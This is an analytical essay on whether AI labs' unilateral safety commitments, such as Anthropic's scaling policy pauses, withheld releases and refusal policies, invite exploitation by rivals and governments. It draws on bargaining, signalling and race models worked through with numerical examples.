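# Do Unilateral Safety Commitments Make an AI Lab Exploitable by Competitors and Governments?

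## What labs promise, and what it would mean to exploit a promise

A unilateral safety commitment is a public promise by one AI lab to give something up for the sake of safety, whatever other labs do. The labs discussed here, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and compete for the same customers, researchers and computing power. Their promises include stopping training under certain conditions, withholding a finished model from the public, and refusing particular uses. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has put more of its promises in writing than most labs.

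When a lab makes a unilateral safety commitment, rivals learn which moves it has ruled out, and governments learn what they would have to force it to give up. Whether they use that knowledge, and who is harmed if they do, is a separate question from what the lab loses through the restraint itself, though the two are easily confused.

### Pauses, withheld models and refusals

Anthropic (2023) made the best-known promise to stop in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and called the pause perhaps its most notable feature.

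The RSP is a safety framework, meaning a published policy that links dangerous model abilities to the safeguards they require. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

Every such framework relies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic took the idea from the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens, and called its own levels AI Safety Levels. In the 2023 version, a model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions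 of dollars in damage. A model could also reach level 3 by succeeding at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

Staff had to test for warning signs during training. Before training went past the threshold, the company had to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. The pause trigger required the company to delay training or release if a safeguard was not ready.

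Anthropic has since dropped the trigger, as Semafor reported, but it has kept thresholds. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. An appendix contains commitments that apply only where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These are conditional commitments, which bind a lab only if others act in a stated way or only while the lab is ahead.

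Withheld release works differently, because the model already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report accompanying the model) that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the jump in its abilities. Only a handful of organisations got access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against sensitive biology questions. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. This is staged release, with access widening as safeguards improve. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later put the delay at four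 months, presumably counting from some point before the announcement. Competitors learn from even a short hold that the ability is within reach.

A refusal policy bars certain uses of a lab's models, whoever the customer is. In its 2023 RSP, Anthropic committed to maintaining and enforcing rules against catastrophic and high-harm uses, and to keeping the option of cutting off access. The hard cases involve powerful customers, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over what the military may do with Claude. Labs also turn away some customers because of who they are. Constantin reports that Amodei counted turning away firms under Chinese control among Anthropic's sacrifices. Unlike a pause, which ends when the safeguards are ready, a refusal has no built-in end, so anyone who wants it gone has to get the lab to change its mind or do without the lab.

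### Plain cost and exploitation

Keeping these commitments is expensive even if nobody responds to them. Plain cost here means what a lab loses in that case. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes these losses. A careful developer spends more on testing and research, accepts limits on how its product performs, forgoes some lucrative products altogether (such as a certain kind of facial recognition) and may lose the advantage of being first.

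In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" among US labs that are seldom more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. So a delay can hurt a lab less than its length suggests. Askell and colleagues had already warned that being first may be worth little in AI, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research.

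Suppose a lab promises to wait three months before releasing any model that crosses a certain threshold, then trains such a model and loses $30 million in sales during the wait. Its rivals carry on as planned and no official objects. The whole $30 million is plain cost, even if some customers switch to a product a rival was already selling, because no rival or official has acted differently in response to the promise.

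Now suppose one rival reads the promise, sees a three-month gap in the market, and cuts a month off its own safety tests to launch within it, taking another $20 million in contracts from the waiting lab. This is a rival response, a change in competitors' conduct that the commitment caused. Suppose too that a ministry wants the model at once and cancels a $10 million contract when the lab declines to waive the wait. This is targeted pressure, meaning threats or penalties intended to make a lab drop its commitment or to punish it for keeping it. The lab has now lost $60 million, half of it through exploitation. The skipped month of testing should also be counted, although it isn't a financial loss, because the lab made its promise to lower the risk and the rival's hurry has raised it.

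Exploitation, then, is a gain that a rival or government makes through rival response or targeted pressure, at the expense of the lab or its safety aim. A rival that lengthens its own tests because of the lab's promise has responded to it without exploiting it. Some cases are harder to classify. A competitor that takes a contract the lab refused may have changed its plans to do so, or may simply have been the next candidate. If it pursued the work because the lab had refused, that counts as a rival response. Askell and colleagues use "exposure" for everything a company stands to lose when others fail to return its cooperation. That term is too broad here because it covers both plain cost, which a lab can budget for in advance, and exploitation, which depends on what other people decide to do.

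### The same lab without the promise

An estimate of exploitation should compare a lab with how the same lab would have fared had it promised nothing. Comparing it with another lab would mix in differences of size, talent and luck. Even without the promise, the lab would still have faced government constraints. In the summer of 2026, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use entirely for several weeks, and officials' worries forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Delays that a government imposes regardless of what a lab has promised should not be attributed to the promise.

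A lab that has made no commitment may also hold back voluntarily. When Anthropic (2026) revised its policy in April, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even when the policy doesn't require a pause. The November delay came after the pause trigger was gone, and Amodei presented it as voluntary. The losses from that delay therefore result from restraint itself, not from a promise of restraint.

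The comparison between labs with and without commitments should cover both their commercial position and their safety aim. Suppose the ministry asks for a use that the committed lab has promised not to allow, and the uncommitted lab agrees the same afternoon. The uncommitted lab receives no threats and loses no contract, so counting only penalties would make it look better protected, even though it has given up the safety aim. If the ministry can get an equally good model from a competitor the next day, the committed lab has incurred a penalty and prevented little. If the ministry can't, the refusal has achieved something, and how much depends on how long the ministry has to wait.

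Rivals could exploit a lab's promise by overtaking the lab while it waits, taking the business it refuses, or relaxing their own standards. Some policies allow for relaxing standards in advance through an escape clause, which lets a lab relax a commitment, for instance when a rival does not match it. The usual argument for doing so rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models already create. By this argument, once one careless model is on sale, the next adds little risk. In 2023 Anthropic rejected that reasoning in a footnote that excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for judging its own, expressly to avoid a race to the bottom.

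Governments can apply more direct pressure by demanding a waiver, excluding the lab from public contracts, or penalizing it by law or regulation. Litigants can sue over the text of a promise, a risk that a lab without commitments avoids. Such lawsuits fit the definition of exploitation awkwardly, because the usual complaint would be that the lab broke its promise rather than kept it. A suit counts as exploitation only if a rival or government gains by it in one of the ways above. Published promises also give critics something to quote, so a lab that says little is harder to fault. One commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), an essay by a researcher who helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy, worried that companies would learn "to say and do as little as possible about safety".

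### Three views of lone restraint

Anthropic now argues, in its 2026 policy, that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this has not yet happened, so the argument is a forecast. Christiano worried in 2023 that a pause in the West alone might similarly push development into laxer jurisdictions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to the prisoners in game theory, each of whom does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. OpenAI's objection is instead about who has the right to decide. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it argued that the pace of AI should not be left to "any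 one lab, company, or special interest group".

Others think visible restraint sets standards that competitors end up following. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. In Christiano's version, outsiders can press a lab to improve once its policy is public and concrete. Restraint may also persuade as a costly signal, an act that shows a party's intentions because a party without them would not make the sacrifice. The spread of safety frameworks fits this view, but Amodei's account of recruiting is his own testimony, and we can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also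 speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that rivals who copy the leader's safety practices also copy its haste, which is a bad trade if the practices are still inadequate.

A more sceptical view is that a promise its maker can rewrite binds nobody and mainly misleads those who trust it. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could change its commitments by publishing the change and getting its own board's approval. Christiano thought this was much better than nothing but wanted effective independent oversight. When Anthropic replaced many of those commitments in 2026, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated this as a question of trust and asked how far the company had broken its word. If he is right to ask, rivals and governments have less to exploit than it seems, because a lab under enough strain will amend the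 text before it suffers for keeping its promise, and the loss falls on whoever relied on the earlier version. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the framework would evolve, but it also called the framework a public commitment, and a reader at the time could reasonably have given more weight to either phrase.

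## Theory of commitment: when a promise deters pressure and when it invites it

If a lab can rewrite a promise once keeping it becomes painful, a government that dislikes the promise has a reason to make keeping it painful. The lab might do better if it had no way to retreat. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that a bargainer's "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", so when one side's gain is the other's loss, he can win by visibly and irreversibly giving up some of his own choices.

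### The house buyer's bet

In Schelling's example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale, but knows the buyer could pay more and has no reason to believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him. The seller must therefore accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

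Schelling argued that a threat can't deter someone who has already bound himself to the act in question. Threatening him anyway only guarantees that both sides get hurt, so a sensible opponent won't do it. A lab with a refusal policy would like the same protection, but a commitment made after the ultimatum arrives provides little of it.

The other side also has to see and understand the commitment, or whoever made it has given up flexibility for nothing. Published safety policies meet this condition well. They also let a lab stake its reputation, much as Schelling's union leaders do when they stir up their members before wage talks. The employer then knows that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less than they had demanded. Employees who joined a lab because of what it refuses to do can constrain its managers in the same way.

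Labs do worse at making the commitment hard to undo. The seller in the example could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, warning that he will otherwise sell the house for $16,000 and the third person will collect nothing. The power to release someone from a commitment should therefore lie with somebody who won't negotiate. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave that power to the company's own board, which a government can approach directly.

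The wording of a commitment also affects how well it resists pressure. Schelling thought that people hold to principles more convincingly than to numbers, because nobody believes a negotiator will refuse to yield over a few cents an hour. By that reasoning, a lab can defend a ban on a whole category of use more easily than a monthly cap on it. But an opponent can argue that the concession he wants doesn't breach the principle, and a bargainer who is ready to give in will welcome the excuse. Schelling warned that visible loopholes weaken a threat, since the other side can foresee how the threatener will excuse himself from carrying it out. An escape clause weakens a lab's promise in the same way. If the clause lets the lab drop a safeguard that a rival lacks, an official who wants the safeguard dropped will begin by pointing to a rival without it.

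Schelling also noticed that making an extortionate threat often requires an ordinary negotiation to attach it to. In talks about tariffs on cheese and cars, a country can threaten a purely punitive tariff on other goods unless the agenda excludes them. A government may be a lab's customer, regulator and export authority at once, so in a dispute over one use of one model, it can use its power in any of these roles. The lab has no agreed agenda to restrict such threats, only whatever limits the law sets.

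### When both sides dig in

The tactic can also fail when both parties use it. Suppose the buyer and the seller bargain by post, and each signs an unbreakable offer before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer offers $16,000 and the seller asks for $19,000, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

Vincent Crawford's 1982 model gives reason to doubt that stalemates are rarer when commitments are weak enough to break. In the model, two parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each party decides whether to back down. Backing down carries a penalty, and each party learns only its own penalty, after it has made its demand. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that when large penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither party would want to depart)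 includes some chance of disagreement. A plausible explanation is that small penalties make bold demands attractive, because the other party will probably back down and, if it doesn't, the bold party probably can. Both parties therefore make bold demands, and occasionally both face penalties too large for either to back down.

A lab and a ministry could reach a deadlock without either being foolish. Suppose the lab announces a refusal that it expects to soften, and the minister sets a deadline that he expects to extend. Then the lab's staff sign an open letter, and reporters ask the minister whether a supplier now makes policy. Both sides now find it harder to back down. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that familiar bargainers, roughly those who won't persist in a course that both would rather abandon, agree at once. But a ministry and a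 young company arguing for the first time about how a new technology may be used are hardly familiar in that sense.

### What a signal has to cost

Unlike the seller in Schelling's example, who can read the bet, outsiders can't see how much breaking its word would hurt a lab. That depends on how many employees would leave, how customers would react and how much the founders would mind. Outsiders have to infer it from what the lab does, and they know that a lab that would give in to pressure would still want to look resolute.

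Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling deals with this kind of problem. In his standard example, employers can't observe an applicant's ability. A degree can reveal it even if the courses teach nothing useful, provided that less able people find the degree so much harder to earn that they don't bother. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on how AI may make cooperation harder, restates this condition by limiting signalling to behaviour that leaves anyone who fakes it worse off overall. An announcement that a lab indifferent to safety could make just as easily therefore carries little information.

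Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a state's leaders to make its intentions credible. They can sink costs by spending money on something such as mobilisation, which they pay for whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them only if someone challenges them and they back down. The usual example of this harm is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public threat. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they suffer no audience cost if the threat succeeds. But tying their hands also raises the risk of war, because a leader who would otherwise have conceded may now fight.

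Refusal policies come closest to tied hands. The lab loses almost nothing by having such a policy if no important customer asks for the forbidden use, and if one does, the lab's reputation suffers only if it gives in. Money spent on safety testing is a sunk cost, gone whether or not the lab later yields. The spending shows outsiders that the lab cares about safety in general, but it gives the lab no new reason to hold to a particular refusal.

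Pause triggers are harder to classify. Publishing one ties the lab's hands with little immediate loss, since its reputation suffers only if a model crosses the threshold and the lab keeps training. But Fearon's leader faces an opponent who chooses whether to test him, while a pause trigger applies once the lab's own model is capable enough, even if every rival and official has ignored the commitment. The lab then loses sales for as long as the pause lasts. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these installment costs, meaning costs that fall in the future whatever the other side does. Quek also describes reducible costs, which a party pays in advance and can recover by keeping its word. A lab could create one by leaving a deposit with an outside body that returns it after five years of compliance.

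Real cases mix sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilising an army does both, because it is expensive and also improves the odds of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. Once he allowed for both effects, bluffing became possible, which it never was in Fearon's model. A lab's security spending is also mixed. It shows concern, and it makes the promise easier to keep, because a lab that has already secured its model weights will face a shorter pause when it reaches the threshold. By analogy with Slantchev's result, a lab of only middling resolve might spend visibly on safety to look firmer than it is.

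In Quek's experiments, low-cost sunk, installment and tied-hands signals were no more credible than costless ones, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, which the sender can recover by keeping its promise, added credibility even when they were low. The experiments concerned signals between states, but if people judge companies similarly, a lab gains little credibility from a modest sacrifice unless it can recover what it gave up by keeping its promise.

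CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It classed unilateral policy statements and public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as reducible costs. One of its three case studies, on companies, contrasted OpenAI, which published a system card with GPT-4, with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. CSET counted the delay as an installment cost that made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible, because the company had accepted a possible loss of revenue.

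That is reasonable evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up money for safety at the time, but weaker evidence of how it would behave under a penalty years later, with far more revenue at stake. CSET cautioned that companies may think about the costs of signals differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. Both problems make it harder for an official to estimate how much a lab would endure before giving in.

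*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why such evidence becomes less reliable over time. The paper is about how the United States might convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both reasons apply to labs. The first, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to keep an actor honest today may look trivial once AI has multiplied what the actor could gain by breaking its word. The second, the type shift problem, is that the actor's aims may change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. Ordinary audience costs may then be too small. Patell and Guest suggest adding foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make the betrayal difficult or impossible. For a lab, the nearest equivalent would be never building the forbidden ability into its models,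 though a government could still demand that the lab add it unless retraining were impractical.

To resist pressure, a lab has to convince a government that it won't bend, whereas a rival has to believe that the lab is sincere about slowing down and won't race ahead if the rival slows too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that costly signals can build this kind of trust if trustworthy actors will take more risk for the sake of mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The signal must be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy actor but not a trustworthy one. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. A lab that pauses first sends such a signal, and unlike a refusal that nobody challenges, the pause puts even a sincere lab at some disadvantage. So a lab can have a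 deserved reputation for stubbornness with governments while its rivals still doubt that it would wait for them.

### A government decides whether to press

Suppose a government wants a lab to do something the lab has refused to do. The government gains 10 if the lab yields. It loses 3 by pressing, in officials' time, legal work and bad press, whether or not the lab yields. If the government thinks the lab will yield with probability p, it expects a net gain from pressing when 10p is greater than 3, so it presses if p is above 0.3.

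The lab faces a penalty of 40 if it holds out. Giving in would also harm it, because employees would leave and customers would trust it less. The lab yields when the penalty exceeds this harm. The government doesn't know how large the harm would be and thinks any value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, so it sees a 0.4 chance that the lab will yield. It presses because its expected gain from doing so is 4, which is more than 3.

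Now suppose the lab adopts a binding device that adds 20 to the cost of breaking its word. It might sign a contract to pay a foundation that much if it reneges. This is Schelling's bet, but with a third party that has good reason never to release the lab. The government now puts the lab's cost between 20 and 120. The lab yields only if its cost is below 40, which has a probability of 0.2. Pressing would bring an expected gain of 2 at a cost of 3, so the government leaves the lab alone, and the lab never has to pay the foundation. But if the government could raise the penalty from 40 to 60, the chance of success would return to 0.4 and pressing would again be worthwhile.

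The example so far assumes that the government wants only compliance. Suppose it also gains 4 whenever it punishes a lab that holds out, because other suppliers see the punishment and become more compliant. Its expected gain from pressing is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, so it presses even with the binding device in place.

| Lab's cost of breaking its word | Gain from making an example | Chance the lab yields | Expected gain from pressing (cost: 3) | Does the government press? |
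|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 20 to 120 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | No |
| 0 to 100 | 4 | 0.4 | 6.4 | Yes |
| 20 to 120 | 4 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Yes |

If p is the chance that the lab yields and w is the government's gain from making an example of a lab that refuses, the government presses whenever 10p + (1 − p)w is greater than 3. When w is above 3, that holds even if p is zero, so no binding device can deter the government. When w is 2, a device can still deter it, but only by reducing p below 0.125, whereas 0.3 was low enough when w was zero.

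A half-believed promise is therefore dangerous to hold. In the first row of the table, the government presses a lab whose true cost of breaking its word is 90, although that lab will never yield. The government wastes its 3 and the lab takes a penalty of 40 because the lab couldn't show how firm it was. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a fuller model of military deterrence. When audience costs are small, irresolute defenders bluff, so challengers sometimes test a defender who then fights. The paper adds that the evidence for audience costs large enough to bind leaders is thin.

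Firmer promises deter a government that wants compliance, but they don't deter one that wants to make an example of the lab, and they can leave the lab worse off. When the example is worth 4 to the government, it presses with or without the device. Without the device, the lab yields 40% of the time, with an average loss of 20, and otherwise suffers the penalty of 40, for an expected loss of 32. With it, the lab yields 20% of the time, with an average loss of 30, and its expected loss rises to 38. But the device also halves the chance that the refused use goes ahead with the lab's help, which may be well worth the extra loss of 6 if the use is dangerous enough. Sawada and colleagues likewise find that strong audience costs can lock defenders into fights with opponents whom nothing would have deterred, and that being able to create larger audience costs can lower a defender's payoff.

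One proposed solution is for the defender to bind itself only in how it communicates. Before learning how much it will care about a particular dispute, it commits to a rule that matches each level of resolve with a visible action, but it remains free to fight or concede. Since the rule fixes what each action means, even an action that takes very little effort is enough. A lab could try something similar by requiring its board to announce, before any negotiation, whether the lab would accept penalties for a given refusal. Somebody outside the lab would have to make sure the board didn't bluff.

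A government's threat against a lab is also more credible if the government wants to make an example of it. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, the threatener usually has no reason to carry it out. A government that wanted only compliance might therefore drop the matter after a firm refusal, and a lab that expected this would be less likely to yield. But a government that also wants to discourage other suppliers from refusing still has a reason to punish the lab. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be a case of such punishment.

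Punishing a lab to make an example of it could also backfire, for instance if other labs came to its defense or voters objected. Suppose this backlash reduced the government's payoff by 2 each time it punished a holdout. Pressing even the half-believed lab would then bring 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, slightly less than the 3 the government gives up by applying pressure, so it would leave the lab alone. A lab without a strong binding device might therefore get more protection from allies who would make its punishment embarrassing for the government.

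The example is simplified in ways that could mislead. It treats the government's beliefs as fixed, although a lab that gives something up to bind itself also reveals something about how much it cares. In the example, the lab can't sue or appeal to the public, and the government can't commit to an ultimatum and then find it harmful to back down, as a bargainer can in Crawford's model. Each side also faces a single yes-or-no decision, whereas in practice an official might ask for a string of small waivers, each too minor to be worth a public fight. Schelling recommended this tactic against an opponent who can retaliate only on a grand scale.

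The example also leaves out other labs, except as an audience for the punishment. If a competitor will supply the refused use, the government gains less from the lab's surrender. Suppose that gain falls from 10 to 5. The chance of success must then exceed 0.6 before compliance alone justifies pressing, so a government that only wants the work done won't press even a lab whose promise is half believed. But if punishing the lab as a warning to others is still worth 4, the government expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 from pressing that lab, which is above the threshold of 0.6 × 5 = 3, and it goes ahead. Competition can thus remove the practical reason for pressure while leaving the punitive one in place. The example also leaves out time, and a rival that used a long dispute to pull ahead could hurt the lab more than the penalty does.

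## Models of races: how a rival responds when one lab slows down

When one lab pauses, a rival gains ground just by carrying on as before. Whether the rival also speeds up, or skips tests to get ahead, depends on how the pause changes what it gains from a little more effort. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the standard terms for this. Two firms' actions are strategic complements if aggressive play by one makes aggression more profitable for the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes it less profitable. Discounts are usually complements, because a shop has less reason to cut its prices when its neighbour stops cutting. If effort in an AI race is also a complement, a rival will respond to one lab's restraint by easing off, but if it is a substitute, the rival will push harder.

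### A contest and a shared danger

Suppose labs A and B compete for a prize of 100. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined effort, and effort costs 1 per unit. If A's effort is e, B's best reply is √(100e) − e, the point at which a little more effort would add as much to B's expected winnings as it costs. When both labs choose their best replies, each spends 25, has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of 25.

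If A publicly commits to spending only 16, B's best reply is to spend 40 − 16 = 24, and A's chance of winning falls to 40%. If A commits to 4, B spends 16 and A's chance is 20%. B gains from A's restraint but eases off rather than speeding up, because it can now spend less and still be more likely to win than A.

| A's effort | B's best reply | A's chance of winning | A's expected profit | A's expected profit if B stayed at 25 |
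|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 16 | 24 | 40% | 24 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 16 | 9.8 |

The last column shows A's profit after plain cost alone, and A does better than that once B reacts. When A spends 16, B's profit rises from 25 to 36, but B would have made almost as much by still spending 25. So B gains without exploiting A, in the sense used here. If effort also makes the race dangerous, A's cut serves its safety aim too, since cutting its own effort by 9 lowers the combined effort by 10.

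The second example gives the opposite result. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) examines what happens when one country cuts its pollution and the others are free to respond. For labs, suppose the next unit of activity is worth 30 minus the lab's current level of activity, and harms each lab by an amount equal to the total activity of both. Each lab expands until the next unit's value to it equals the harm it suffers from that unit. Its best level is therefore (30 minus the other's level) / 2, so both choose 10.

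If A cuts its activity to 4, another unit of activity does B less harm, so B expands to 13. Total activity falls from 20 to 17. It would have fallen to 14 had B stood still, so B undoes half of A's cut. A's payoff, its gains minus the harm it suffers, starts at 50. The cut alone would lower it by 36, to 14. B's exploitation of the cut lowers it by another 46.5, to −32.5, although B gains only 9 by expanding.

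Brandt's *Unilateral actions* (2003) restates Hoel's model and shows that, under its usual assumptions, other countries always offset part of one country's cut but never all of it. Hoel also found circumstances in which a unilateral cut raises total emissions, though this simple example can't reproduce them. He concluded that pressing one's own government for unilateral cuts "might not be particularly sensible".

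How far this applies to AI depends on the rival. B expands because it had been holding back for fear of the total danger, and A's cut eases some of that fear. A lab that ignores the danger would not expand for this reason. The loss Hoel describes therefore comes from somewhat responsible competitors, such as a lab that keeps an expensive safeguard only because it thinks the industry as a whole is close to an accident.

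Restraint can also reverse Hoel's result by changing what rivals believe. In Brandt's model, countries have similar costs, and one of them learns privately that cutting pollution is cheap. When it cuts, the others learn this too and cut more. Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, reach a similar result for a country that knows the damage to itself is severe and cuts its emissions before negotiations begin. A lab that stops because of something alarming in its own tests might persuade rivals through either kind of signal, if they think their models are much like its own. But Brandt warns that the country most likely to move first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it will probably be disappointed.

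### Leaders and laggards

In both examples, the labs start out equal. Suppose instead that A values the prize at 150 while B still values it at 100. A now spends 36 and B spends 24. If A limits itself to 25, B raises its spending to 25. B spent less when an equal competitor cut back, but here it spends slightly more because the leader is now close enough to catch. B's best reply is highest when A spends the same amount as B.

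Models of races that unfold over time have the same feature. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds that both firms in a two-stage patent race step up their research if the follower catches up. People seem to behave similarly. In a laboratory patent race reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was highest among players who were tied.

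When the leading lab pauses, a laggard that had nearly given up can start competing again, and both may then move faster than before. A pause by the laggard should ease the race, because it widens the gap. This is a problem for the view that the leading lab is the best one to set an example, since its pause is the most likely to intensify the race.

A rival's response depends heavily on the size of the lead. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A lab that far ahead could give up some of its lead to work on safety without provoking a response, provided it resumed development in time. But if US labs are seldom more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, few pauses would be that safe.

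In these models, the race has a finish line, but Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. A lab overtaken during a pause would then have later chances to recover, unlike a firm that loses a patent race.

What a laggard does when it catches up also depends on how hostile the two sides are. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial competitor uses a risky technology only if it draws level. A pause that lets it draw level could therefore lead to the deployment the leader feared. Under high hostility, they instead associate a larger gap with more risk, because a desperate laggard gambles. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, likewise contrasts a front-runner that can pause from a position of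 strength with a laggard tempted to cut corners. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, also found that human players who fell behind took more unsafe steps.

### Rivals that cut safety to win

A rival can respond by changing how careful it is, as well as how hard it works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how careful to be. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

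When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to win.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider a leader that binds itself to be more careful despite the competition, but their model can be applied to that case. If the leader promises a safety level of 0.5, the second team, which is 0.3 behind in capability, can win at a safety level just under 0.2. It does so, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. If the leader instead promises complete safety, the second team can win at a level just under 0.7 and has no reason to take more risk than that, so the chance of disaster drops to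 about 30%.

The leader loses the race with either promise. The moderate promise also makes the world more dangerous, while the extreme one makes it much safer. A promise reduces the danger only if its safety level is above 0.6. The exact numbers are not reliable, because they assume that the rival knows precisely how much safety it can keep and still win. But they do show that a leader can lose to a less careful rival and still reduce the danger.

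More competitors generally raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a zero chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if every team knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Knowledge is harmful because teams gamble when they learn that they are weak or that a competitor is close behind.

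In that model, the competitor with the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. If skipping a month of tests barely improves a competitor's odds of winning, the competitor has little reason to skip them, whatever its rival has promised.

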